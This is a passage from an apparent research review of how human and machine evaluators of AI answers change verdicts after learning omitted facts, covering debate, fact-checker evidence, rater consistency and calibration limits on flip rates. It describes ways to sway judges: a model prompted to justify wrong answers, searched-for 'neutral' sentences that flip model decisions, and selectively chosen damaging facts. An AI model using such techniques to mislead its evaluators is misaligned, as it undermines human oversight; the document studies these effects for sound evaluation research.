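Carro and colleagues found that accuracy stayed about the same when people discussed a question after reading a debate about it. The 127 participants talked in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes. The debate had led to corrective flips in 16.5% of cases and harmful flips in 5.5%. The discussion led to corrective flips in another 4.7% and harmful flips in another 5.5%. Everyone in a group had already read the same arguments, and perhaps few had new facts to offer.

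Earlier debate experiments also suggest that new facts matter. According to Carro and colleagues' review, short debates did not help people answer reading-comprehension questions when access to the text was limited. But debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could draw on a text the judge could not see, which gave the judge information as well as arguments.

Machine judges reacted less predictably than people. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Most other models showed no significant change. Flip rates from machine judges would therefore be a poor guide to how people respond to the same arguments.

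### Sources to check against

Evaluators can also look for omitted facts themselves if they have the sources. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using sentences from answers by Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The researchers focused on the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence and showed different parts of the fact-checker's output to separate groups of raters. All the raters could also search the web.

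Unassisted raters were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for those who saw only the search results and quotations. No other version significantly improved accuracy. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly and made no significant difference on those it had got wrong. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% where it was right, but made raters less accurate than unassisted ones where it was wrong, so there was no significant overall gain.

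Different people judged with and without the quotations, so the gain of four percentage points doesn't show how many verdicts would flip. Jain and colleagues also counted "Can't confidently assess" as wrong, so part of the gain may have come from raters who would otherwise have been undecided.

When the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, the quotations no longer helped, and the version with the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. Unassisted accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, apparently through practice. Practised raters may have learned to find the relevant facts on their own, in which case the quotations would have added little. A flip rate measured with novices could therefore overstate the rate for experienced evaluators.

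One group of raters saw two outputs from the fact-checker that argued for opposite verdicts, similar to a one-round debate. They did no better than raters without assistance. Raters in this group could look things up, while participants in the experiment by Carro and colleagues were told not to consult other sources. Opposing arguments may help most when they are the evaluator's only source of facts.

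Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared three kinds of supporting information. At CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, they had 162 people check 15 answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong, including one that placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. A third of the participants could read the full article, a third saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation written by another model.

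| Supporting information | Answers accepted | Accuracy | Time per correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 46 seconds |
| Three paragraphs | 64.7% | 83.1% | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | 25 seconds |

Chance could explain the differences in accuracy, but the three groups made very different mistakes. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, these averages imply that people accepted about 60% of the wrong answers when they had the AI explanation, 26% when they had the article, and 19% when they had the three paragraphs. People with the explanation also accepted about 98% of the right answers, compared with 91% for people with the article, which made the explanations look less harmful overall.

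Evaluators' accuracy with each kind of support therefore depends on how many answers are wrong. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong, the same behaviour would have made people about 95% accurate with the explanation and 90% accurate with the article, even though those with the explanation missed more than half of the errors. An AI company whose model is usually right could easily conclude that explanations make people better evaluators.

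Irons and colleagues set up the explanations partly to mislead. They prompted the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. The model sometimes pointed out the error anyway. More neutral explanations might have led participants to make fewer mistakes.

Short extracts can also omit context. People given the three paragraphs accepted only about 84% of the right answers and were particularly reluctant to accept lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article. Irons and colleagues speculate that people rejected these answers when the extract was too short to confirm them. If so, a partial source can cause harmful flips even though everything in it is true.

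Sources help evaluators only if they read them. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw an AI system's verdicts on eight claims and could click to open two documents behind each verdict. Of these people, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies, people followed links to outside websites only 10% to 28% of the time.

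One of the claims was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without producing as much energy as it took to build. The passage it came from said that this may be true of a badly placed windmill, but that one on a good site could produce that much energy in three years or less. The claim left out the part about good sites. Participants would have had to know this already unless they opened the document, where they could find it at once.

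Participants relied on the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Warren and colleagues attribute this to the evidence, but every participant had access to it, so the experiment can't show how people would have judged without it. Participants who didn't use the AI's verdict could only choose to "do more research", whether they thought the AI was wrong or couldn't tell. A switch to that option would therefore not necessarily have been a flip, even if the experiment had recorded participants' earlier judgments.

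Another approach is to show people evidence for and against each option without recommending one. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested this with people reporting illegal online content. When the AI made a mistake, accuracy fell less with this approach than with a conventional recommendation and explanation. When the AI was right, accuracy was 82.0% with this approach and 86.7% with the conventional one, a difference that could be due to chance. The task was to report content rather than judge AI answers, but as in the debate experiments, evidence on both sides helped protect people from a wrong adviser.

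### Giving machine judges a search tool

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave machine judges a tool that splits an answer into single facts and checks each one through a web search. They wrote pairs of long factual answers, added errors to one answer in each pair, and had the judges pick the more accurate one. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o chose correctly 63% of the time without the tool and 81% with it. A more detailed prompt alone raised its accuracy to 78%, most of the gain the tool had produced. Using the tool with that prompt raised it to 80%.

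Human annotators without the tool picked the more accurate answer in 77% of the cases where they expressed a preference, and called 18% of cases a tie. Findeis and colleagues did not give them the same search results, so it is unclear how many wrong choices the annotators would have reversed with that information.

This kind of tool is also poorly suited to finding omissions because it checks only what an answer states, and every statement in the ibuprofen answer would pass.

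### What each experiment added and what changed

The table covers the experiments that measured verdicts with extra information or compared different kinds of it.

| Study | What the researchers added | How much | Did the same person judge twice? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaviya and colleagues | Details about the user | About nine per question | No | People preferred the same model in all three pairs; machine judges switched in all three |
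| Saunders and colleagues | Critiques by a model | Up to eight per summary | No | Model-written summaries with a reported flaw rose from 54% to 78%; average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 |
| *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* | A critique by a model | One, shared by four people | No | Ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 6, compared with 3, 6, 6 and 8 from the original reviewers |
| Rahman and colleagues | A debate | Three rounds | Yes | 26% flipped; accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% |
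| Rahman and colleagues | A single adviser | Three rounds | Yes | 37% flipped; accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | A debate | Three rounds | Yes | 26% flipped across three groups; accuracy in the main group rose from 41.3% to 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | A single adviser | Three rounds | Yes | 43% flipped; accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% |
| Jain and colleagues | Search results and quotations | A selection for each sentence | No | Accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.3%, but the gain disappeared once raters had practice |
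| Irons and colleagues | Source text or an AI explanation | A full article, three paragraphs or one explanation | No | People accepted about 26%, 19% and 60% of wrong answers, respectively |
| Warren and colleagues | Evidence behind an AI verdict | Two optional documents per claim | No | People used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong; everyone had access to the evidence |
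| Findeis and colleagues | Web search for machine judges | A check of each stated fact | No people received the tool | GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 63% to 81% with a simple prompt and from 78% to 80% with a detailed one |

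## How often verdicts change when no relevant fact is added

A spontaneous flip is a change of verdict that happens when an evaluator judges an answer again without learning any relevant new fact. If 15% of verdicts flip after evaluators learn an omitted fact, but 10% would have flipped anyway, the fact may explain only a third of the changes. The flip rates from the experiments on AI debate include an unknown number of spontaneous flips.

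### Disagreeing with others and with oneself

Researchers often report how much evaluators agree with one another, which takes only one round of judging. Fewer ask the same people to judge the same answers again, which is the only way to measure directly how often verdicts change when no relevant fact is added.

Suppose two groups judge the same answer, and half of each group accepts it. In the first group, half the people would always accept the answer and half would always reject it. In the second, everyone is undecided and chooses as if by tossing a coin. Two people picked at random from the same group disagree about half the time, whichever group it is. If everyone judges the answer again, nobody in the first group changes their verdict, but about half of the second group does.

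Disagreement between evaluators does set a rough upper limit on spontaneous flips. Let p be the probability that a particular evaluator accepts the answer on any one occasion. That evaluator's chance of giving opposite verdicts on two occasions is 2p(1 − p). Averaged over all evaluators, this gives

spontaneous flip rate = disagreement rate − 2 × variance of p

The variance is 0.25 in the first group, which gives a flip rate of 0%, and 0 in the second, which gives a flip rate of 50%. The formula assumes that people don't remember their first verdict and that their standards stay the same.

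The baseline flip rate also depends on whether the first verdict was an acceptance or a rejection. Suppose evaluators accept 80% of answers each time and 10% of all verdicts flip. The flips must then split evenly, with 5% of all verdicts changing in each direction, so about 6% of acceptances flip but 25% of rejections do. The lower figure is the right baseline for an experiment that reveals facts only about accepted answers.

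### When the same people judge twice

Trained experts are fairly consistent when they judge the same answers twice. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where researchers compare two AI answers to a question about scientific literature. To check the quality of the votes, the team had the experts judge a sample of 400 comparisons again at least two weeks later. The experts gave the same verdict 94% of the time. At most 6% of the verdicts flipped from one answer to the other, because some of the changes may have been to or from a tie or "both bad".

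A second expert with a similar background agreed with the first 82% of the time. By the formula above, about a third of the disagreement came from experts' inconsistency with their own verdicts and the rest from stable differences between experts. Experts in the humanities and social sciences agreed with each other least (78%) but with themselves most (96%), while those in healthcare agreed with each other most (87%) and with themselves least (91%). Each field had only 100 comparisons, so chance could explain the differences between fields.

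Ordinary users were less consistent. In the three-day repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants gave the same verdict in 68% of 75 comparisons. They kept their preference 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Some of the 24 changes were probably moves to "about the same", which participants chose in 18% of judgments in the study's main data. If they chose it equally often in the second session, about 10 of the changes were true reversals, a spontaneous flip rate of about 14%.

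These participants compared two answers to their own questions, and only one answer used personal information about them. The choice was largely a matter of taste. The experts in *SciArena* had a more factual task and an hour of training, and may have remembered some of their earlier votes.

Flips are harder to count when answers are scored on a scale. *Exploring LLM-based chatbot effectiveness in answering questions* (Smyth and Tsichlaki, 2026) reports scores for 60 chatbot answers about corrective jaw surgery. When 20 answers were scored again after four weeks, the new accuracy scores agreed with the originals with a kappa of 0.69. If chance agreement was about 50%, roughly three of the 20 scores changed. Most answers had scored 4 or 5 out of 5, so a one-point change would often leave an answer above any reasonable cut-off.

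A second rater scored all 60 answers for accuracy, and these scores matched the first rater's with a kappa of 0.81. This suggests that the first rater agreed more with the second rater than with their own earlier scores. The difference could be due to chance, since the first rater rescored only 20 answers, but their standards may also have changed.

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) provides clearer evidence of such a change. One annotator rated some images again after six months. Agreement between the two sets of ratings was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.54 (a measure that penalises large differences more than small ones), and most changes were by a single step. After examining the changed ratings, the researchers concluded that the annotator had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented people, and that the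 images themselves were not ambiguous. Growing strictness of this kind pushes verdicts in one direction, so an experimenter who revealed omitted facts months after the first verdicts could mistake it for an effect of those facts.

### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Most datasets used for RLHF contain few repeated items, so Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They searched PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets that allow this comparison. In PRISM, people score AI responses, and in PluriHarms, they score how harmful a user's prompt is, from 0 to 100. The researchers called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points.

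By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The median annotator in PRISM was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, far above the overall 20%. The two figures can differ this much if a few consistent people contributed many of the pairs.

None of these percentages measures how often verdicts flip spontaneously. Someone who gives scores of 90 and 70 is inconsistent by this definition but stays on the same side of a cut-off at 50. Some of the differences were also appropriate. PluriHarms had only seven pairs of similar prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues considered one prompt more harmful than the other in four of them. In the other three pairs, which were equivalent in meaning, 17% of the 281 comparisons showed a gap of more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls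 and 0 to a reworded version of it.

Inconsistent annotators also tended to be more lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms annotators into halves by consistency, and the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Leaving out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

The paper's abstract describes the 13.2 points as another effect of excluding raters, but in the detailed results it is the difference between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. If both halves rated the same number of prompts, excluding the less consistent half would raise the mean by only 6.6 points.

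The 18.6% measures how much the majority label depends on whose verdicts count. It is not a flip rate either, because no annotator changed a verdict. Leaving out the same number of people at random would also change some close majorities, so inconsistency may not explain all of the 18.6%. People who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent, so a filter for consistency could favour people with strict views, whether or not they judge more carefully.

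Ghafouri and colleagues argue that careless annotators don't explain the inconsistency, because it persisted among people who passed attention checks. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of it, so researchers can't easily screen out inconsistent people in advance.

### Four kinds of response to a rating question

Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four kinds by how much of a real preference lies behind them. They illustrate these with 44 cases from PRISM in which someone rated an identical exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. Because they selected cases with different scores, the numbers don't show how common each kind is among all ratings. The last column of the table is an inference from the definitions, not a result of their study.

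| Kind of response | Cases | Example | Likely reaction to an omitted fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no real opinion | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Flips often, but about as often after a trivial fact or no fact |
| Constructed preference: the person forms an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind | 14 | A neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" scored 87 and 54 | Flips easily if the fact draws attention to a new consideration, and may flip back later |
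| Measurement artifact: the person misreads the answer or the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | May flip because the person reads the answer again, whatever the fact is |
| Genuine preference: the person has a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 | Flips only if the fact bears on something the person cares about, and then usually stays flipped |

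If these predictions are right, a high flip rate could come mainly from people whose opinions were already weak. Ghafouri and colleagues consider someone who prefers answer A in 75% of contexts to have a weak but usable preference. By the formula for two occasions, that person would give opposite verdicts 37.5% of the time.

If people construct a preference only when asked to judge, a reminder might change their verdict as well as a new fact would. A pharmacist who already knows that ibuprofen interacts with warfarin might accept an answer recommending ibuprofen while thinking about the dose, then reject it when reminded of the interaction. An experimenter who assumed the interaction was news to the pharmacist would count this as a flip caused by an omitted fact.

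Repeated judgments also can't show that people understand the question differently. One evaluator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent and still disagree, no matter how many facts they share.

### How far evaluators agree with one another

Agreement rates for pairs of answers depend heavily on how researchers count ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas from different AI systems. Two people gave exactly the same verdict only 44% of the time but avoided opposite preferences 90% of the time. Most of the remaining 56% were not reversals, because one person had a preference and the other saw a tie. Two machine judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, matched exactly 82% of the time but avoided opposite preferences only slightly more often than people did.

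In Afrasyab's study, two independent clinicians either approved or rejected each of 50 replies. They agreed on 74% of them, with a kappa of 0.47. Their approval rates imply that the lenient clinician approved 11 of the 13 disputed replies and the strict one only 2, so most of the disagreement came from a difference in strictness. Such a difference can be very stable, and it wouldn't cause either clinician to change a verdict spontaneously.

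Agreement can be much higher when experts apply a detailed scale to factual answers. In *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*, two specialists scored 180 chatbot answers about sexually transmitted infections on six criteria. Their scores never differed by more than one point. They gave identical scores to 97% of the answers on whether a reader could act on the advice and to 86% on completeness, which had the lowest agreement of the six. The specialists may have had different ideas of what an answer needed to include.

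People agree less when they rate interpretations. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people rated AI interpretations of what someone had said. A single person's ratings had a reliability between 0.49 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect. Roughly half of the variation in the ratings reflected differences between the responses, and the rest came from the raters or chance. Averaging several people's ratings gave acceptable reliability.

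There is less evidence on how well non-experts match experts. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports that human annotators agreed with domain experts about 70% of the time, compared with about 64% for a group of AI annotators. Current models may do better. Zhao and colleagues also reviewed 133 votes from the wider research community and judged 74% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 9% wrong. But they were assessing votes already cast, and it's easier to find an existing verdict reasonable than to reach the same one independently.

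The way people read answers might help to identify unstable verdicts. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded annotators' reading as they compared pairs of answers. Those who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice disagreed with others more often, while rereading was more common among people who agreed. The researchers interpret going back and forth as a sign of indecision. If they are right, these annotators may also be more likely to change their verdicts without new facts, but the researchers did not have them judge the same pairs again. Annotators showed no general tendency to choose the first or the second answer.

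### Author labels and harmless sentences

The simplest baseline is to have people judge again without any new information. Another is to add information that shouldn't matter, as Haverals and Martin (2026) did with author labels in *The Human-Authorship Halo*. They used a book by the French writer Raymond Queneau that retells one minor incident in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own versions in 30 of them. Evaluators chose which of two passages better matched a style such as science fiction or Cockney.

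The evaluators were 556 people and 13 language models. The passages were shown with no labels, correct labels, or swapped labels, so that in the swapped condition GPT-4's passage was attributed to Queneau.

| Author labels | People who chose GPT-4's passage | Models' choices of GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3. In a second experiment, 14 models judged the same pairs of passages under both sets of labels and reversed their choices in 32.5% of 5,846 cases. That experiment had no human judges, so the 32.5% applies only to models.

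Each person in the first experiment saw only one kind of labelling, so the results give only a minimum for how often people would reverse their verdicts. If the same people had judged under both sets of labels, at least 13.7% of their verdicts would have had to flip. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because in the models' second experiment 32.5% of the choices reversed while the total moved by only 25.8 points.

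Labels can influence people more on literary style because it is a matter of taste. Queneau's fame may also have contributed to the effect on people, since the follow-up tests with plainer labels involved only models. People seemed to resist the labels when they could check a rule. One exercise banned the letter "e", and GPT-4's version broke the rule nine times. When this version was correctly labeled, 12 of 31 people chose it, but only 6 of 33 did when it carried Queneau's name. Models chose it more often under Queneau's name, 23 of 36 times compared with 11 of 38. The samples are small, but the results suggest that an author label would sway people less on a question like the safe dose of ibuprofen than on style.

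Machine judges can also change their answers after reading a harmless sentence. In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested four decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options and assign each a probability. The researchers added background that fitted the question but left the correct answer unchanged. Jev, one of the four models, initially gave the right option on a climate ethics question a probability of 97%. After the researchers added a sentence about future generations, Jev switched to a wrong option with a probability of 54%.

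Adding a single neutral sentence moved 2.2% to 8.4% of correct decisions to a wrong option the researchers had chosen beforehand. When the model writing the sentence was given that option as a target, 16.2% to 21.6% moved. Software that tested up to 64 additions per question, building on the most promising ones, found one that worked for 61.4% to 73.2% of the decisions.

Three human annotators checked 250 of the successful additions. For 91.6% of these, a majority agreed that the text was natural, left the correct answer unchanged and contained no decisive evidence for another answer. The annotators did not answer the questions with and without the additions, so the experiment did not test whether people are as easily misled as the models. Searching for the most effective additions produced between 8 and 28 times as many flips as adding one neutral sentence, depending on the model.

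### Disagreement that no fact should remove

Measuring a baseline this way can make all variation look like error. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that much of it is legitimate, because an item may be ambiguous, people may genuinely disagree, or several answers may be correct. It cites earlier research that found plausible variation in at least 20% of the data examined.

Some differences between people are also regular enough to look like personal standards. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examined four annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their agreement was modest, with kappas between 0.31 and 0.41, but each had recognisable habits. For example, one chose "neutral" most often and another "contradiction".

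The same dataset shows that error and legitimate disagreement can occur together. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), the four annotators explained their labels for 500 items, then reviewed their own explanations and one another's, rejecting some as mistakes. An average of 1.5 different labels per item remained after the annotators checked their own work, and 1.28 remained after they checked one another's. These disagreements concern the meaning of sentences, where people have less reason to differ than they do about harm or helpfulness.

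Two evaluators of the ibuprofen answer could know everything about warfarin and still disagree about whether a short answer needs the warning. If only one changes their verdict after learning about the interaction, the other may still have taken it into account. But the mistakes that the annotators found in their own labels also looked like ordinary disagreement at first, so researchers can't assume that every verdict left unchanged by a new fact reflects a difference in values.

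## How to measure a flip rate and what it should be

A flip rate means little without a comparison group, because some flips are spontaneous. It also needs a benchmark, since even a careful evaluator should flip some verdicts.

### Subtracting the flips that would have happened anyway

The raw flip rate after an omitted fact includes spontaneous flips. To subtract them, researchers can give a second group a neutral statement, which is true, on the same subject and about as long, but has no bearing on whether the answer is acceptable. For the ibuprofen answer, it could be the year the drug went on sale. Then

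excess flip rate = flip rate after the omitted fact − flip rate after the neutral statement

Suppose 200 evaluators learn an omitted fact and 46 of them flip, while 22 of another 200 flip after a neutral statement. The raw flip rate is 23%, and the excess flip rate is 23% − 11%, or 12 percentage points. For two independent groups, the standard error of this difference is

√(0.23 × 0.77 / 200 + 0.11 × 0.89 / 200) = 0.037

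The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 5 to 19 points. Narrowing it to 3 points on either side would take almost 1,200 evaluators per group. The interval is too narrow if the verdicts aren't independent. If each group had only 20 people who judged ten answers each, even a weak correlation of 0.1 between one person's flips would widen it to about 2 to 22 points.

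The excess is a net figure. A fact that reassures someone may prevent a flip that would otherwise have occurred, so an excess of 12 points could mean that the fact caused flips in 15% of cases and prevented them in 3%. The neutral statement may also affect judgments, for example if people take it as a hint that the answer is flawed. Comparing the results with those of a third group that judges again without any statement would show whether it does.

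### Corrections and new mistakes

Evaluators can become more or less accurate at the same flip rate. If 18% of all verdicts flip from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong, the flip rate is 23% and accuracy rises by 13 points. If those shares are reversed, the flip rate is the same but accuracy falls by 13 points.

Researchers should split the flips in the neutral group in the same way. Suppose its 11% consists of 6% corrective and 5% harmful flips:

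| | Corrective flips | Harmful flips | All flips | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the omitted fact | 18% | 5% | 23% | +13 points |
| After the neutral statement | 6% | 5% | 11% | +1 point |
| Difference | 12 points | 0 points | 12 points | +12 points |

In this example the fact caused no net increase in harmful flips, which the raw figures would not have shown.

It also helps to know how many verdicts were initially wrong. If 30% were wrong, and corrective flips made up 18% of all verdicts and harmful flips 5%, then 60% of the wrong verdicts were corrected and about 7% of the right ones became wrong. These calculations require a reference verdict for each answer, perhaps from experts who have seen every relevant fact. Where those experts still disagree, researchers can report how many verdicts changed in each direction between accept and reject, but not which flips were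 corrective.

### How often a calibrated evaluator should flip

When a calibrated evaluator is 90% sure that an answer is acceptable, it is acceptable 90% of the time. Let p be the evaluator's confidence before learning a fact and q their confidence afterwards. The evaluator can't know q in advance, but its average over all the facts they might learn has to equal p. If they expected new facts to lower their confidence on average, they should already have lowered it.

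Denain and Steinhardt, in *Beliefs Across Time*, illustrate this with forecasts of rain on Fridays. A forecaster who says 80% every Monday and 20% every Tuesday can't be calibrated on both days, because it can't rain on both 80% and 20% of the same Fridays. A forecaster who says 50% every Monday, then 60% on half the Tuesdays and 40% on the other half, can be calibrated on both days.

This sets a limit on flips. The evaluator's doubt after learning the fact, 1 − q, must average 1 − p, and it can't be negative. To flip the verdict, doubt has to reach at least one half. If this happens in a share f of cases, those cases alone add at least f/2 to the average, so f/2 can't exceed 1 − p. Therefore

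flip rate ≤ 2(1 − p)

This applies Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity that can't be negative can reach a given multiple of its average. The limit is 20% for an evaluator who is 90% sure and 80% for one who is 60% sure. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, states the same rule in multiples: nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence in something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. Going from 10% doubt to 50% is a fivefold increase, so its chance is at most 20%.

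The limit is a ceiling, and the expected rate depends on how much the facts reveal. If some facts lower the evaluator's confidence to r and all the others raise it to s, the share that lower it is

(s − p) / (s − r)

For an evaluator who starts at 90%, this gives the following results:

| Confidence after an unfavourable fact | Confidence after any other fact | Share of facts that are unfavourable | Flip rate |
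|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 95% | 8% | 8% |
| 50% | 100% | 20% | up to 20% |
| 60% | 100% | 25% | 0% |

In the top row, the fact settles the question, so the evaluator corrects the 10% of verdicts that were wrong and changes no others. In the third row, an unfavourable fact leaves the evaluator thinking the answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. If they reject the answer each time, they flip twice as many verdicts as in the top row, but half of those flips turn a correct verdict into a wrong one, and accuracy stays at 90%. A higher flip rate therefore doesn't indicate better judgment.

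In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show that someone who controls the evidence can reach the limit even with a perfectly rational audience. In their example, a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty, and convicts if the chance reaches 50%. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor instead designs one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, and has to report the result honestly. It incriminates 60% of defendants, half of whom are guilty, and the judge convicts them all despite knowing what the prosecutor is trying to do. The judge started out 70% sure of innocence, so the limit, 2(1 − p), is also 60%.

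Researchers can also use the limit to check how sure evaluators say they are. If 40% of verdicts flip, calibrated evaluators can't have been more than 80% sure on average, so a group that claimed to be 90% sure was overconfident or overreacted to the facts. A flip rate only slightly above the limit is weak evidence of either problem. If everyone in the group of 200 had been 90% sure, the limit would have been 20%. Their raw flip rate of 23% is higher, but its confidence interval runs from 17% to 29%, and some of those flips were spontaneous. A rate below the limit doesn't prove that evaluators are calibrated, since people who never change their minds have a flip rate of zero.

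### When the limit does not apply

The figure of 2(1 − p) assumes two possible verdicts and an evaluator who switches at 50%. If the evaluator rejects an answer only when their confidence falls to c or below, the limit becomes

flip rate ≤ (1 − p) / (1 − c)

If people choose "cannot tell" when they are between 30% and 70% sure that an answer is acceptable, an evaluator who starts at 90% has to fall to 30% to flip, and the limit on the flip rate drops from 20% to 14%. A cautious evaluator might instead reject any advice on medicines unless they are more than 83% sure that it is acceptable. If they start at 90%, the limit rises to about 60%, so a high flip rate for medical answers could reflect appropriate caution.

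The limit also assumes that if someone picks facts because they favor one verdict, the evaluator allows for it. Suppose 90% of answers are acceptable, and a critic searches every answer for something damaging, finding it in all the unacceptable answers and 60% of the acceptable ones. An evaluator who knows this and sees a damaging fact should lower their confidence that the answer is acceptable only from 90% to 84%, because the critic finds something damaging in most acceptable answers too.

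Another evaluator assumes that the fact came up by chance, and that such facts are ten times as likely with an unacceptable answer as with an acceptable one. That evaluator's confidence drops to 47%, so the verdict flips for 64% of all answers, more than three times the limit. Only 10 of those 64 points correct a wrong verdict, so accuracy falls from 90% to 46%. Every fact in this example is true, and the evaluator is wrong only about how the critic chose it.

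The condition failed in the school experiment by Gehlbach and colleagues. The one-sided readers were about 71% confident on average, which would put the limit at 58%, well above the roughly one-third who switched. But the second article always opposed the first, and participants had no way to allow for this, so the comparison can't show whether they were calibrated. Their average confidence in whichever option they favoured fell only from 71% to 67%, even though many had switched.

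### Testing changes in confidence

An evaluator can overreact to a fact without flipping. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a test for this that doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. It compares how far people's beliefs move with how much more certain they become:

movement = (new belief − old belief)²

uncertainty = belief × (1 − belief)

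excess movement = average movement − average reduction in uncertainty

For a calibrated person, excess movement is zero on average. Someone whose beliefs keep moving a lot without becoming more certain is probably overreacting.

Suppose evaluators are each 90% sure that an answer is acceptable. If one falls to 60%, movement is 0.09. Uncertainty rises from 0.09 to 0.24, so the reduction is −0.15 and the excess is 0.24. If another rises to 100%, movement is 0.01, uncertainty falls by 0.09, and the excess is −0.08. The average excess is zero if a quarter of the evaluators fall to 60% and the rest rise to 100%. If 40% fall, the average excess is 0.048, which suggests overreaction. The flip rate would be zero in both cases because nobody drops below 50%.

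The test can't detect any error by evaluators who start at exactly 50%, because their excess movement is always zero. It also needs a lot of data. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only when total movement is at least 3, which would take about 100 evaluators in the example where a quarter of them fall.

Random errors in reported confidence are a more serious problem, because they look like changes of mind in the test. If the errors have a standard deviation σ, they add 2σ² to excess movement. For errors of 10 percentage points, that is 0.02, nearly half the excess in the example of overreaction. A neutral statement shouldn't change anyone's belief, so researchers can use the excess movement in the neutral group to estimate how much the errors add, then subtract that amount.

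Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who had repeatedly estimated the chances of nearly 300 geopolitical events. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified. Reporting errors would have to be implausibly large to explain the excess. But the forecasters revised their estimates as news came in, and people who learn a single fact about an AI answer may behave differently.

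A simpler check is whether people's initial confidence predicts the direction in which they revise it. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fit a line through the data:

change in belief = slope × initial belief + constant

The slope is zero for a calibrated reasoner. A positive slope means beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. The researchers tested six language models as they reasoned step by step, and the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. The models were mostly working through their own reasoning, so the result doesn't show how they, or people, would react to an omitted fact.

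Human evaluators' reporting errors would distort this check too. Someone who accidentally reports too high a number will probably report a lower one next time, which makes the slope negative. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the check to AI agents, interprets a negative slope as overreaction. Careless reporting could therefore look like overreaction on both tests.

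### What a flip is worth

Some flips matter much more than others. Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much it improves a decision. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) write in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* that information "only has value if it changes the decision".

In their example, an authority will adopt a clean-air policy only if it expects the policy to prevent more than 500 strokes. It currently estimates 375, so it would reject the policy. Learning that the true number is 450 would not change that decision. If it learned that the number is 700, it would adopt the policy and gain 200 prevented strokes beyond the 500 needed to justify the cost.

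For an omitted fact, the equivalent is

value of a fact = probability that it changes the choice × average loss avoided when it does

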